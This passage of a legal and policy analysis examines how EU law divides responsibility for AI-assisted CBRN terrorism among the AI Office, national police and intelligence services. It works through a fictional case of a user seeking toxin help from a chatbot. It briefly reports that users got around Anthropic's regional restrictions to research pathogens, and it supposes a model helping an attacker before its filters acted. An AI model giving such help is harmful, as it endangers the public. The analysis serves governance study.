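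Police work is also national. *EU CBRN Security policy and activities*, by the Commission official Wojtas (2026), lists the case of a Tunisian man whom police arrested in June 2018 for making ricin, a plant poison, in his flat in Cologne. A German court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Under Article 88 TFEU, Europol, the EU's police agency, may take operational action only in agreement with the countries concerned, and only national authorities may use coercion. Europol could therefore have analysed the man's contacts but not searched his flat.

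Two EU directives require employers and operators to contain dangerous organisms in laboratories so that they do not infect staff or escape. These rules mainly concern accidents, so each country largely decides who may hold a dangerous pathogen and how to guard it against theft. In France, laboratories need authorisation from the medicines agency to work with listed microorganisms and toxins. In Denmark, a biosecurity centre issues licences. National authorities also decide on most export licences under the EU's dual-use regulation.

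The two weapons conventions bind states. All 27 EU members have joined both, but the EU itself is a party to neither. Under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, each state must take the measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more demanding. States must make violations a crime, set up a national authority and declare certain chemicals. They must also admit international inspectors, which the biological convention does not have.

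A government that relied entirely on the AI Office to deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism would therefore still be responsible under international law for prevention on its own territory. This could also give a government a reason to act against a model that the AI Office had left alone, although it would probably have to show that its measure was proportionate under EU law. The EU's part in the conventions is mainly diplomatic. For 2025, for example, EEAS's *EU recaps its action against the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* mentions a new action against the re-emergence of chemical weapons and impunity for their use. (The EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

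### What the EU adds

Of the areas left to the member states, the EU has the most influence over criminal law. The 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires them to treat researching, developing, making, possessing, acquiring, transporting, supplying or using CBRN weapons as a terrorist offence if the person has a terrorist aim, such as seriously intimidating a population. Because the offence covers research and development, a person can commit it before owning anything dangerous.

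The directive also makes it a crime to receive training for terrorism. Its recitals count self-study on the internet as training if its purpose is to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence, and a series of conversations with a chatbot would probably qualify. Giving such training is also a crime, but only if the provider knows the skills are meant for terrorism, so a company whose chatbot answers an unknown user does not commit it. National prosecutors bring the cases in national courts. The directive does not apply in Denmark.

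For health emergencies, the EU relies on a 2022 regulation on serious cross-border threats to health, which covers biological and chemical threats, whether deliberate or not. Governments must have preparedness plans, report on them and alert each other through a common warning system. Each country still runs its own hospitals and decides on quarantines and vaccination campaigns. The treaty articles on health threats and civil protection let the EU support and coordinate national action but not harmonise national laws. As a result, the EU can impose stricter requirements about biological risk on chatbot companies than on national health ministries.

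The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), a Commission department set up in 2021, works on vaccines, treatments and other medical supplies for emergencies. On 23 November 2026 the Commission published five HERA roadmaps, each using one threat as a model for a wider group. Nerve agents are the model for all CBRN threats, according to The Brussels Times' *Health emergency blueprints spotlight various EU vulnerabilities*. They are a poor model for a radiological attack or a contagious pathogen, although the roadmaps on pandemic influenza and Ebola would help with some biological attacks. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană publică cinci foi de parcurs* reports that the nerve agent roadmap stresses quick access to antidotes, diagnostics, protective equipment and decontamination products, and that the five roadmaps neither determine the public health response nor commit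 anyone to fund it.

The EU also pays for rescEU, a shared reserve of emergency equipment and teams. In January 2024 the Commission allocated almost €70 million to Italy, Poland and Romania to develop CBRN detection capabilities for it, according to Agence Europe's *EU invests nearly €70 million*. Other countries can ask for help from the reserve in an emergency.

The Commission does not always know how well prepared the member states are. In July 2024 it presented them with a survey on CBRN preparedness, with answers due by 16 September. After the deadline, its civil protection department had to remind governments that some had not replied. By contrast, a model provider that ignored a request from the AI Office would risk a fine.

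Much of the remaining support consists of training. Wojtas describes exercises in Romania, Poland and Spain between 2023 and 2025 in which police, hospitals, regulators and emergency services from neighbouring countries practised together, mostly for the theft of radioactive material. The Madrid exercise also included a power cut. A course on detecting radiological and nuclear material in May 2025 had 33 participants from 19 member states. An EU-funded project on stadiums found that staff knew little about CBRN threats and that stadiums often had no plans, in some cases because no law required them. None of the exercises Wojtas describes involved AI.

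If an attack happened, a government could invoke the solidarity clause, Article 222 TFEU. The EU and the other member states must then act jointly to help, and the EU must mobilise the means available to it, including military resources that governments provide. Help on a country's territory depends on a request from its political authorities, and the other governments choose how to contribute. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France instead invoked the mutual defence clause in the Treaty on European Union, under which governments help one another directly.

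### The missing action plan

The Commission, which had adopted CBRN action plans in 2009 and 2017, announced a new one in its internal security strategy of April 2025. Under the counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the new plan was due within the year, and in March Wojtas still listed it for 2026. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had adopted it.

According to the agenda, the plan will propose a more robust EU programme of training and exercises. It will also "explore possibilities to address misuse" of new technologies, including DNA synthesis and AI-enabled biotechnology, which is a cautious promise. A Commission action plan is not a law, so it could not by itself oblige a company or a police force to do anything. The plan could still help by giving officials who work on CBRN security and those who supervise AI models a common programme.

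The agenda describes CBRN terrorism as unlikely but very harmful, and notes that terrorists already use generative AI to write instruction manuals for attacks.

### Which governments can test a model

A government that wants to assess a model's dangers for itself needs people who can test the model. Few EU countries appear to have such people, and none is publicly known to test models for CBRN risk.

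| Country | Body | Main role | Publicly known CBRN tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | INESIA | AI evaluation and security | None |
| Germany | BSI | Cybersecurity | None |
| Spain | AESIA | Supervision of AI use | None |
| Ireland | No known testing institute | – | None |
| United Kingdom (not in the EU) | AI Security Institute | Testing of advanced models by agreement | Yes, on chemical and biological misuse |

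France launched INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in early 2025. It is a network of existing state bodies, including the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry, so INESIA should find it easier than an ordinary regulator would to work with classified information. But its members know more about computing and measurement than about pathogens, so it would need help from France's health or defence laboratories to test a model's knowledge of biology.

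Biology is outside the field of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which is a cybersecurity authority. Even within its field, the BSI had trouble getting access to the most advanced models. In April 2026 POLITICO spoke with officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only the BSI confirmed that it was talking to the company, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Spain's AESIA monitors whether companies and public bodies use AI safely, which is closer to a regulator's work than a laboratory's.

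Ireland has little capacity for this kind of testing, but it matters more than its size suggests because several large American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. It has no separate civilian intelligence agency, and its national police, the Garda Síochána, also handle state security. One organisation therefore does both police work and national security work, which the AI Act treats differently.

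Britain's institute shows the resources needed to do better. The Decoder reports that it has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) explains that the institute can offer technical experts double the normal civil service salary because the government counts the cost as research spending. It also has a faster hiring procedure. By contrast, the AI Office's technology specialists have contracts that the Commission renews every year, for at most six years.

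The EU plans to build its own testing capacity, but for cybersecurity. The Commission wants it to operate from 2027 and to support the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reports that the wider plan consists mostly of recommendations and relies on negotiated access to American models.

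The only CBRN tests known to be under development for a public authority in the EU are therefore those the AI Office has ordered from its consortium of outside experts. On the public record, a market regulator is ahead of the national security bodies. Defence laboratories and intelligence services may run their own tests and would have good reason to keep them secret. But several of the cybersecurity agencies POLITICO asked had almost no contact with Anthropic about its most talked-about model, so it is unlikely that many governments have a large hidden programme.

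### One suspicious user

In 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of possible biological misuse of its models, involving research on chikungunya, bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, and toxins. The users had got around the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic banned them but did not name them publicly. It said they were working scientists and that it could not be certain of their intentions, according to Axadle's *Global AI Rules Urged After Claude Bioweapon Research*.

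In a clearer case, Marelle, the fictional developer of the model M2, runs its European business from Dublin. A man in Leipzig spends three weeks asking its chatbot how to make a toxin, and writes that he wants to use it on a crowd. M2's filters block most of his requests. Nobody has been hurt when Marelle's monitoring software flags the account and an employee reads the conversations.

| Question | Rule | Where there is no clear rule |
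|---|---|---|
| Must Marelle tell the AI Office? | Only after a serious incident, or if the attempt undermines its case that M2 is safe enough | Serious attempts that harm nobody |
| Must Marelle tell the police? | Yes, if its chatbot is a "hosting service" | Whether a chatbot is one |
| Who investigates the man? | German authorities, with help from Europol if they want it | – |
| Can the police demand the conversations? | Yes, directly from Marelle, if EU evidence rules cover chatbots | Whether they do |
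| May the AI Office pass on what it knows? | It may exchange information with national authorities and warn them | Whether it must, when, and through which channel |
| May Germany keep its findings from the AI Office? | Yes, to protect security | Whether anyone must tell the office that M2 helped |
| Must anyone warn other AI companies? | No | How a warning would work |

#### Telling the authorities

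Marelle probably doesn't have to tell the AI Office yet, because nobody has been harmed and so no serious incident has occurred. This remains true even if M2 gave a few useful answers before the filters stopped him. Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice requires a company to go to the police.

The Digital Services Act might require Marelle to report the man. Under Article 18, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. Marelle's chatbot fits that definition when it keeps conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them. But people mainly use it to generate answers, which users do not provide. The Court of Justice has not decided whether such a chatbot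 is a hosting service. I think the duty should apply to a chatbot that saves conversations, because the man typed the incriminating text himself.

The duty to report also depends on what the company knows. The Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so a company that never looks at suspicious conversations has little to report. The Code asks signatories to monitor their models after release, and a company that does so can acquire a duty to report that it would have avoided by not looking.

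The case is harder if the man uses a study app that another company built on M2. Marelle may see his questions but not his name, and the app's owner, who knows his name, may never read the questions. Article 18 does not specify how the two companies should combine this information.

Marelle also has to decide which police force to contact. If it can tell that the man is in Germany, it should inform the German authorities. If he hides his location, as the users in Anthropic's cases did, Marelle can contact the Irish authorities, Europol or both, so police in Dublin could be the first to read about a plot in Leipzig. Europol may accept personal data directly from companies and then has to find out which countries the case concerns.

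National criminal law may add a duty to report. Germany and France punish people who know that certain serious crimes are being prepared and do not report them, but such laws generally require knowledge of a planned crime rather than a suspicion. EU data protection law should not prevent Marelle from reporting voluntarily, since the law's recitals treat telling the authorities about possible crimes as a legitimate interest.

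#### Investigating the man

Once the German police know about his attempts, the division of work is fairly clear. Prosecutors can treat them as a terrorist offence if he wants to intimidate the population, or under ordinary criminal law if he wants to poison a crowd for purely personal reasons. If he seems to be working for a foreign government, the intelligence services will become involved. The AI Office can ask Marelle how M2's filters performed and evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, but it cannot question the man.

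The police will want the full conversations. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let judicial authorities in one country order a service provider in another to hand over data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover services that process data for their users only if storage is "a defining component" of the service. A chatbot could fail this test, which is stricter than the one for hosting. The German authorities would then need to ask Ireland for help, which is slower. If he had accomplices outside Europe, the authorities would depend even more on foreign help. The European Commission (2026) wants Europol to work more closely with trusted non-EU countries to get data on people who pose a terrorist threat.

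#### What the AI Office may pass on

If Marelle told the AI Office about the man voluntarily, or the office learned of him from an answer to one of its questions, the office could warn Germany. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the office to keep the information confidential, but it preserves the Commission's ability to exchange information with member states and issue warnings. The article also leaves intact any duty to provide information under national criminal law.

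The Act does not oblige the AI Office to report a dangerous conversation to the police or the intelligence services, and it sets no deadline and names no contact for doing so. The Office's regular contacts are the national regulators that enforce the Act. An official who found such a conversation in a company's file would presumably call Europol, but would be using their own judgment, with no procedure to follow.

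The rules on sharing information with countries outside the EU are narrower. The Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" under a confidentiality agreement, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which has the most experience testing models for this kind of risk, is not a regulator.

#### What Germany may withhold

Suppose the police arrest the man the day before his attack and find that M2 had helped him with the hardest step. This would be valuable evidence for the AI Office, which must judge whether Marelle's safeguards work. No rule obliges the German authorities to share it. Article 346 TFEU protects Germany's security secrets, and the Europol Regulation contains similar exceptions for national security, intelligence activities and ongoing investigations. If the decisive tip came from an allied service, Germany would normally need the ally's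 consent before passing it on.

Marelle may not learn much either, since the police might ask for data without explaining what they have found. Because the attack did not happen, Marelle has no incident to report, and M2 could come close to causing a disaster without the AI Office finding out.

Other developers might not find out either, because the AI Act does not require companies to warn each other. The man could have opened an account with a competitor the day after Marelle banned him. Marelle might warn competitors voluntarily, but it would have to be careful with his personal data.

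### Gaps and accountability

Critics can argue that this division leaves too many gaps. The AI Office supervises the companies but may not know what attackers are trying to do, while the intelligence services may know this but have no authority over the models. Marelle therefore has to guess which foreign services might try to steal M2, and the office has to judge that guess with little threat information of its own. Member states also differ greatly in what they can do. A contagious pathogen would spread across borders, so one police force's failure could harm the whole EU.

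On the other view, these gaps have to be accepted to keep secrets and force under proper control. When police search a home, a judge can review the warrant. Ministers answer to a parliament for their intelligence services, and in many countries a committee oversees the services' secret work. The AI Office has no comparable oversight for spying or arrests and would need it before taking on such work. Allies share intelligence on the condition that few people see it, and might share less if a regulator in Brussels received it too. Companies might also be less open with the AI Office if every document they sent could end up with a prosecutor.

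Users also have an interest in not being wrongly reported to the police. If ten million people a year ask a chatbot about biology and a filter wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them, automatic reporting would give the police the names of 1,000 innocent people each year. Anthropic investigated its five cases closely and still could not be sure what the scientists intended.

I find the second view convincing on who should make arrests, run agents and keep secrets. It does not justify most of the gaps in the Leipzig case, which arise when one body has to inform another. Under the EU's rules on explosives precursors, shops report suspicious purchases and national police investigate them. A similar duty for AI companies, limited to cases that a person has reviewed and that point to a threat to life, would leave the power to investigate with national police. It would still send some innocent people's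 names to the police, but far fewer than automatic reporting would.

The flow of information from governments to the AI Office is harder to fix, because no regulator can demand intelligence under the present treaties. Some of that information may not need to be secret. The counter-terrorism agenda suggests that Europol could publish unclassified versions of some of its reports on trends and threats, and a summary of how attackers try to misuse models would help both the AI Office and the companies. Farrell proposes rapid channels from technical experts to political leaders, but the AI Office's experts also need information from those leaders.

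Neither change would fix uneven capacity. If Marelle's warning reached a police force with nobody who could tell a dangerous laboratory protocol from a student's homework, the force would have to ask Europol or another country for help, and it might not realise it needed to.

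## Whether the treaty limits explain the framing

One explanation for the AI Act's treatment of CBRN risk starts from the treaties. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The EU cannot legislate on national security.
2. It wanted to act on the risk that AI models help people obtain weapons.
3. Market law was the only route open to it.
4. So lawmakers presented a security danger as a systemic risk of a product.

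The drafting history seems to show that lawmakers gave weapons no thought until the last weeks of negotiation, rather than that the treaty limits shaped the AI Act's framing. The treaty explanation is plausible because it fits the final law, but lawmakers who considered weapons only at the end could have produced the same law.

### Other routes the EU could have taken

Premise 1 holds for intelligence, defence and the pursuit of particular plotters, but it is too broad for laws on dangerous goods, as the 2019 firearms judgment showed. After that ruling, lawmakers had little reason to hide a security aim, as long as they could also point to obstacles to trade.

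Premise 3 is close to the truth for binding duties on AI companies, because the alternatives were poor:

- The treaties rule out legislation under the common foreign and security policy, where governments normally decide unanimously.
- The EU's terrorist offences do not apply to a company whose chatbot unknowingly helps an attacker.
- Export controls do not cover a French company's customers in France.
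- Article 352 TFEU, the flexibility clause, allows the EU to pursue its objectives where no other article gives it the power. Every government must agree, and the clause cannot serve the aims of foreign and security policy.

In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy all opposed binding rules on models, so a law that needed unanimity would have failed. Under Article 114, a blocking minority must include at least four governments, so those three could not block the Act by themselves, even though nearly half of the EU's population lives there.

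The treaties also allowed the EU to take a non-binding approach, by paying for a testing laboratory and inviting companies to submit their models, as Britain did. Market law became the only realistic route once the EU had decided to impose legal duties.

### How weapons risk entered the Act

Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal came before the first public generative AI tools and had no specific rules for them. The Council then introduced the concept of a "general purpose AI system". In June 2023 the Parliament added "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023) compares the two concepts.

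The Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks, using red-teaming (simulated attacks) and independent evaluators. The recitals that explain these duties, in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), list the interests at stake as fundamental rights, health, safety, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also mention "potential misuse", alongside copyright and unlawful content, but not weapons, although OpenAI had already published tests of GPT-4's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons that March. The Parliament wanted developers to look for dangers in their models before it showed any particular interest in weapons.

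In the autumn Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models. France and Germany wanted the law to depend on the risk of AI systems rather than models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) says that France, Germany and Italy resisted because of pressure from their own AI companies and preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. Members of the Parliament walked out of a meeting over the demand to exempt foundation models, according to IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation*.

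The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the two tiers but weakened the rules. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out* reported that negotiators provisionally agreed on something close to it after a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. The deal introduced systemic risk as a new category, which *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces to guidance from the Commission and proposals from the Spanish presidency.

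The negotiators created the category of systemic risk before they had settled what belonged in it. In a compromise paper, the presidency of the Council of the EU suggested that providers of models with systemic risks should work with the Commission "to identify potential systemic risks", and that codes of practice would show how to comply.

The list of risks in Recital 110 of the AI Act came from the G7. On 30 October 2023, the G7 countries published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the product of talks known as the Hiroshima Process. It lists, among other risks, the ways such systems can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", for developing, designing, acquiring or using CBRN weapons. Recital 110 repeats most of that sentence and also follows the G7 list on offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that could affect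 an entire city. The match is too close to be a coincidence, and the recital itself attributes the list to international approaches. The EU takes part in the G7, so its officials knew the text well. They or the negotiators probably added the list in the last weeks before the December deal or in the drafting that followed.

CBRN risk therefore seems to have entered the Act as one item in a borrowed list, and only in a non-binding recital. Lawmakers kept the whole list out of the binding definition, including bias, disinformation and privacy, which raise no national security difficulty. This weakens the argument that cautious lawyers would put weapons in a recital because the subject lies close to national security.

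### How the Code's drafters explained their choices

The Code of Practice shows the drafters' reasons more clearly, because the independent experts who wrote it published drafts and explained some of their changes. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes its wording on weapons, and DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* gives its list of risks. It was followed by the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the third draft in March 2025 and the final text in July 2025, which is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

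| Version | CBRN risk | Other risks that every signatory had to consider |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Dual-use science" that enables the development, design, acquisition and offensive use of weapons | Cyber offence, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination |
| Second draft | Weapons attacks, for example through lower barriers to entry | Cyber offence, manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight |
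| Third draft | Attacks or accidents, including a greater potential impact | Cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control |
| Final text | Adds the release and distribution of weapons, and covers "related weapons or materials" | Cyber offence, manipulation, loss of control |

The drafters widened the wording on weapons in the third draft and again in the final text. If they had feared straying into national security, they would probably have narrowed it. They also dropped illegal discrimination from the compulsory list, although the treaties expressly let the EU legislate against discrimination.

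In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) explained that they had concentrated on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some other risks serious but thought that other parts of the Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act, dealt with them better. No comparable EU law covers a chatbot's advice on weapons, so this reasoning favoured keeping CBRN risk in the Code.

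In the second draft, the experts listed what they considered in selecting risks. Some considerations came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it is reversible. The experts also considered whether major international texts, starting with the G7 code, recognise a risk, whether a model's provider can assess it, and whether anyone has already shown how to do so. CBRN risk does well on all of these considerations, which do not include the EU's powers.

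In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for providers that do not sign the Code. This legal question about which document should define the term would arise under any treaty.

In a statement the European Commission published with the final text, the chairs mentioned "challenging legal constraints" without naming them. These could include the treaties, but the third draft suggests a more ordinary explanation. The constraint Oliver and colleagues named there was that a voluntary code should not demand more than the law behind it. They relaxed a commitment to publish safety reports "to better align with the AI Act" and removed a record-keeping measure because the Act did not require it. They also promised to respect the EU treaties, but as a general principle for the whole Code.

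None of these explanations of the risk list cites the limits of EU competence. This counts only slightly against the treaty argument, because governments and EU institutions often discuss such limits in unpublished legal opinions. Lawmakers who used market wording to get around a missing power would also have had good reason not to say so, because a company could later quote them in court.

### Rival explanations

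#### An existing product law

The simplest rival explanation is that the Act was already a product law when general-purpose models arrived. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, say it follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's standard method for regulating goods. By 2023 it had a legal basis, a vocabulary of providers and markets, and a military exclusion, all of which the new chapter on models kept. To treat weapons risk as a national security matter, negotiators would have had to start a separate law.

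This explains the Act's legal form well, but the treaty limits are still part of the explanation. The Commission relied on Article 114 in 2021 partly because the treaties give the EU no general power to protect people from technology. The limits therefore influenced the Act from the start, when the Commission was thinking about job applications and biometrics rather than pathogens.

#### Borrowing from other governments

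US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI the day the G7 published its code. The order covered models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. Two days later Britain opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries signed a declaration that singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. In November 2023, CBRN was near the top of every recent list of serious AI risks available to European negotiators.

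Borrowing best explains why the Act mentions CBRN risk, but it doesn't explain the label "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues show that EU law already used that label for finance and for the largest online platforms.

#### AI safety researchers

Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI had considerable influence on the Code. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

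*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 measures against four risks, one of which was CBRN. The research team included staff of the Future of Life Institute and GovAI. Between 70% and 91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For independent audits before release, the range was 62% to 87%. About 40% of the experts worked in universities, another 40% in non-profit organisations and only 8% in industry.

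The Code includes versions of both measures, but this does not prove that the survey influenced it. The researchers drew many of their 27 measures from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government, which the Code's drafters could also read. On CBRN risk, the AI Act influenced the survey, because Uuk and colleagues took their four risks from Recital 110. Researchers may well have influenced the G7 and the Bletchley summit earlier. In the Code, they mostly turned a risk that lawmakers had already named into detailed procedures.

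Torchio and Goodger report that industry, particularly foreign companies, strongly opposed strict measures on copyright and risk, and that the US administration backed them. The wording on weapons survived, probably in part because OpenAI and Anthropic already tested their models for CBRN risk. The duty therefore required less change from them than a new one on discrimination would have.

#### French, German and Italian resistance

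The three governments' opposition explains why the strictest duties apply to so few companies. It probably also helped make catastrophic harm prominent, because a category meant for a handful of the most advanced models has to be based on risks that smaller models do not pose to the same degree.

The governments' reported objections concerned competitiveness and the regulation of models as such. If governments had seen the duties on models as an intrusion into national security, France, which has nuclear weapons and large intelligence services, would have been likely to protest. According to IAPP, the negotiators also discussed foundation models in the first round in December and the exemptions for national security and law enforcement in the second. This may only reflect a convenient agenda, but it gives no sign that anyone regarded weapons risk from chatbots as part of the national security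 dispute.

### A comparison with the United States and Britain

If a lack of power over defence pushes a government towards duties on companies, other governments should show the same pattern.

| Government | Power over defence | Main instrument | Binding duties on developers that cover weapons risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Very limited | AI Act, 2024 | Yes |
| California | No | Senate Bill 53, 2025 | Yes |
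| New York | No | RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Yes |
| US federal government | Yes | Executive order, October 2023 | Reporting duties, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Britain | Yes | AI Safety Institute, 2023, now the AI Security Institute | No |

The pattern fits this explanation, since the three governments without an army of their own to direct passed laws, while the US and UK governments first relied on an executive order and a testing institute. A plausible reason is that a government with intelligence services and weapons laboratories can test models itself and put pressure on companies in private, while a government without such means has to rely on rules. The US government could also base the reporting duties in its 2023 order on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

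Five cases cannot establish that the treaty limits explain the framing, particularly since the cases influenced one another. California's and New York's lawmakers knew about the federal order and the AI Act, and New York brought its law close to California's. Politics also explains much of the difference. Congress can legislate on both commerce and defence, and it has failed to pass a comparable law more because of its divisions than because of limits on its powers. Britain's Parliament could impose duties on developers whenever a government with a majority wanted it to.

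The United States and Britain have power over defence, but they did not take a purely military approach either. The US government put its AI testing institute in the Department of Commerce, and Britain put its institute in the science ministry. Both governments treat weapons risk as a matter for civilian specialists who work with companies, much as the AI Office does, but their specialists have better access to classified information.

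California is the most useful comparison for wording. Its law defines "catastrophic risk" partly by the number of victims (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries). The binding definition explicitly includes help with CBRN weapons and does not require any effect on a market. A government without power over defence can therefore still refer to weapons directly in its laws.

The comparison with the EU is imperfect, however, because American states have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety, and the EU does not. The legal constraints related to trade also differ, since an EU law under Article 114 must help trade between member states, whereas a Californian law is vulnerable to legal challenge if it burdens trade between American states too heavily.

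The best comparison may be the EU's own nuclear safeguards. The Euratom Treaty gives the Commission an explicit power over nuclear material, so nobody had to present the safeguards as market regulation. Yet, much like the AI Act, they place duties on civilian operators and leave military matters to the states. This suggests that European governments favour this arrangement for dangerous technology even when a lack of EU powers does not require it.

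### Action, legal form and wording

The treaty limits probably had little effect on whether the EU acted on AI and weapons. The EU acted because it was already regulating AI, ChatGPT's success made general-purpose models hard to ignore, and international lists included CBRN risk. Broader EU power over national security might have made action less likely, because governments would probably have insisted on unanimity, which would have let any one of them block the duties on models.

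The limits had a much larger effect on legal form. Article 114 is why the duties fall on companies that supply the EU market, why a model must reach that market before they clearly apply, and why the law has to help trade. Following the same logic, Oliver and colleagues clarified in the third draft of the Code that a provider need not notify the AI Office of a model above the computing threshold if it does not plan to place the model on the EU market. A treaty power written for AI, like the one for nuclear material, might have covered a dangerous model as soon as it existed. But the market form came from a general choice about AI in 2021, in which weapons played no visible part.

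The treaty limits have a smaller effect on wording, and that effect is harder to separate from drafting habit. The 2023 US order describes its most dangerous models as posing a serious risk to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", while the AI Act's definition of systemic risk uses "public security". Lawyers who know the limits of EU power would choose that term almost automatically. But the treaties did not dictate the whole definition, which also refers to the market, because the Digital Services Act describes systemic risk without that reference.

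The treaties also did not make anyone avoid the subject of weapons. The Act names CBRN risks in a recital, and the Code refers to attacks and malicious actors. Recital 110 does omit the G7's reference to non-state actors, which would have brought terrorism to mind, and this is the one change that might show caution. But the negotiators also cut "advanced AI systems" from the same sentence, so they may just have been shortening it.
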